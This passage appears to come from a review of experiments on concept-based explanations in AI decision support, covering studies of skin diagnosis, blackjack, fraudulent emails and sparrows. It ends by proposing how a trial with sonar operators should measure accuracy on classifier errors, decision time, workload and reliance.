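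Clinicians diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions with the help of a model that was right about seven. The model predicted 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and the clinicians could change any of them with a slider and see whether the diagnosis changed. The clinicians were right 78 percent of the time on average, which is better than the model, but no comparison group worked without the concepts, so the clinicians' own expertise may explain the entire difference.

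Seven of the 12 clinicians changed a total of 93 concept values, and only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis. Clinicians agreed with the model 82 percent of the time on images where they changed nothing, but agreed with its original diagnosis only 66 percent of the time on images where they made changes. The lower figure is closer to the model's accuracy of 70 percent, which Furby and colleagues take as a sign that making changes helps people calibrate their trust. But clinicians may have changed values mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis.

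The blackjack study did include groups without explanations. The model suggested a move, and its concepts described features of the cards, such as the player's total. One version of the model was about 99 percent accurate in testing and the other about 81 percent.

| What players saw | Correct moves, accurate model | Correct moves, less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
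| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

Concepts improved joint accuracy in this study, but the evidence is weak. The p-value of 0.042 came from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05. Being able to change the concepts brought no significant further gain.

The players' sense of understanding hardly changed. On a questionnaire about the quality of the explanations, players with the accurate model averaged 0.74 out of 1 when they saw only the suggested move and 0.78 when they also saw concepts. The usual worry is the reverse, that explanations make people feel better informed without improving their performance. Players with the accurate model could have improved just by copying it, so concepts may have helped mainly by persuading them to accept good advice.

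*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the blackjack study for its small groups and for using sliders to set concepts that are either true or false. It reports two larger experiments with 705 members of the public in total. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and those with assistance saw a model that was right on eight of them. The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

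| Assistance | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both experiments, people who saw concepts were not significantly more accurate overall than those who saw only the label. More importantly, on the emails that the model got wrong, people who saw only its label were right about 55 percent of the time, while those who also saw fixed concepts were right about 68 percent of the time. This is direct evidence that named concepts can help people resist a machine's mistake. This benefit did not clearly recur with the sparrows, where concepts helped mainly when the model was right.

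With the sparrows, people did better if they used the controls. They changed 33 percent of the concepts the model got wrong and only 5 percent of those it got right, so they were mostly correcting real errors. But about a third of those who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy from 83 to 86 percent, significantly above the 79 percent with the label alone. The people who made changes may just have been more careful, although excluding the others made no difference with the emails.

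In both experiments, people who used the controls rated the model lower than the label-only group did on whether it could outperform a novice, but the groups' overall trust did not differ significantly. The people who did best with the sparrows were somewhat less impressed by the model, and a drop in trust can be a good sign if it comes from seeing real errors. The sleep scorers, however, gave their highest trust to a detector whose explanations had not clearly made them more accurate.

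Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to recognize, and people use the controls. A blade count would probably be easy to recognize on a clear DEMON display, but it might not be on a noisy one. The researchers deliberately chose bird photographs in which every concept was visible.

### What a trial with operators should measure

Military research is still at an early stage. The Dutch aerospace center tested four levels of explanation for advice on choosing helicopter landing zones, but the results are only suggestive because none of the eight participants did this work professionally and the advice came from a rule-based program instead of a trained network. *From Transparency to Trust*, a proposed dissertation on object detection in defense, describes a planned experiment on whether explanations support justified trust or encourage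 over-reliance when the detector's reliability changes.

A convincing trial would use trained operators and recordings of contacts whose identity is certain. It would compare operators working alone, with a label, with a label and a calibrated score, and with a label, score and explanation. The condition with a label and score is necessary because some explanations include a score, as the sleep detector's does, and the score's effect could otherwise be mistaken for the explanation's. Each recording should also appear in every condition, with different operators each time.

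The main result should be operators' accuracy on contacts that the classifier gets wrong. Overall accuracy can hide this, because people can raise it by copying a good classifier. Measuring accuracy on wrong labels takes many contacts, however. Suppose an explanation raises it from 55 to 68 percent, as it did with the emails. If the decisions were independent, a trial would need roughly 216 decisions on wrong labels in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With 20 operators, that is about 11 wrong labels each. If the classifier is wrong 5 percent of the time, each operator would have to judge about 216 contacts per condition to see that many.

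Adding more errors would shorten the trial, but operators might then become warier than they would be at sea. A similar problem arises if targets are more common in the trial than at sea. One solution is to run a short trial with many errors to test whether operators can detect them, and a longer one at realistic rates to test whether they still look for them.

The trial should also record how long each decision takes, from the moment the label appears. Taking twice as long would be acceptable for the sleep scorers, but not for a Patriot crew with one minute. Workload matters even when there is no deadline, because an operator who is reading one explanation isn't watching the other contacts. Researchers could measure workload by counting how many new contacts the operator misses while reading and by asking how demanding the work felt.

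Finally, to measure reliance, researchers should record the operator's judgment of each contact before and after the operator sees the classifier's output. They could then calculate both of Schemmer's measures and see which kinds of explanation mislead people. Some contacts should have wrong labels with visibly wrong evidence, such as a line from the submarine's own machinery, and others should have wrong labels with evidence that looks sound. An explanation that helps only with the first kind could still be useful, but operators would need to know that it does not protect them against the second.

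Asking people for a first judgment might change the result, since they may defend an answer they have already given. The sleep study's scorers behaved differently when they worked alone first. A crew would often see the label immediately, so some sessions should show it from the start and compare only the final decisions.
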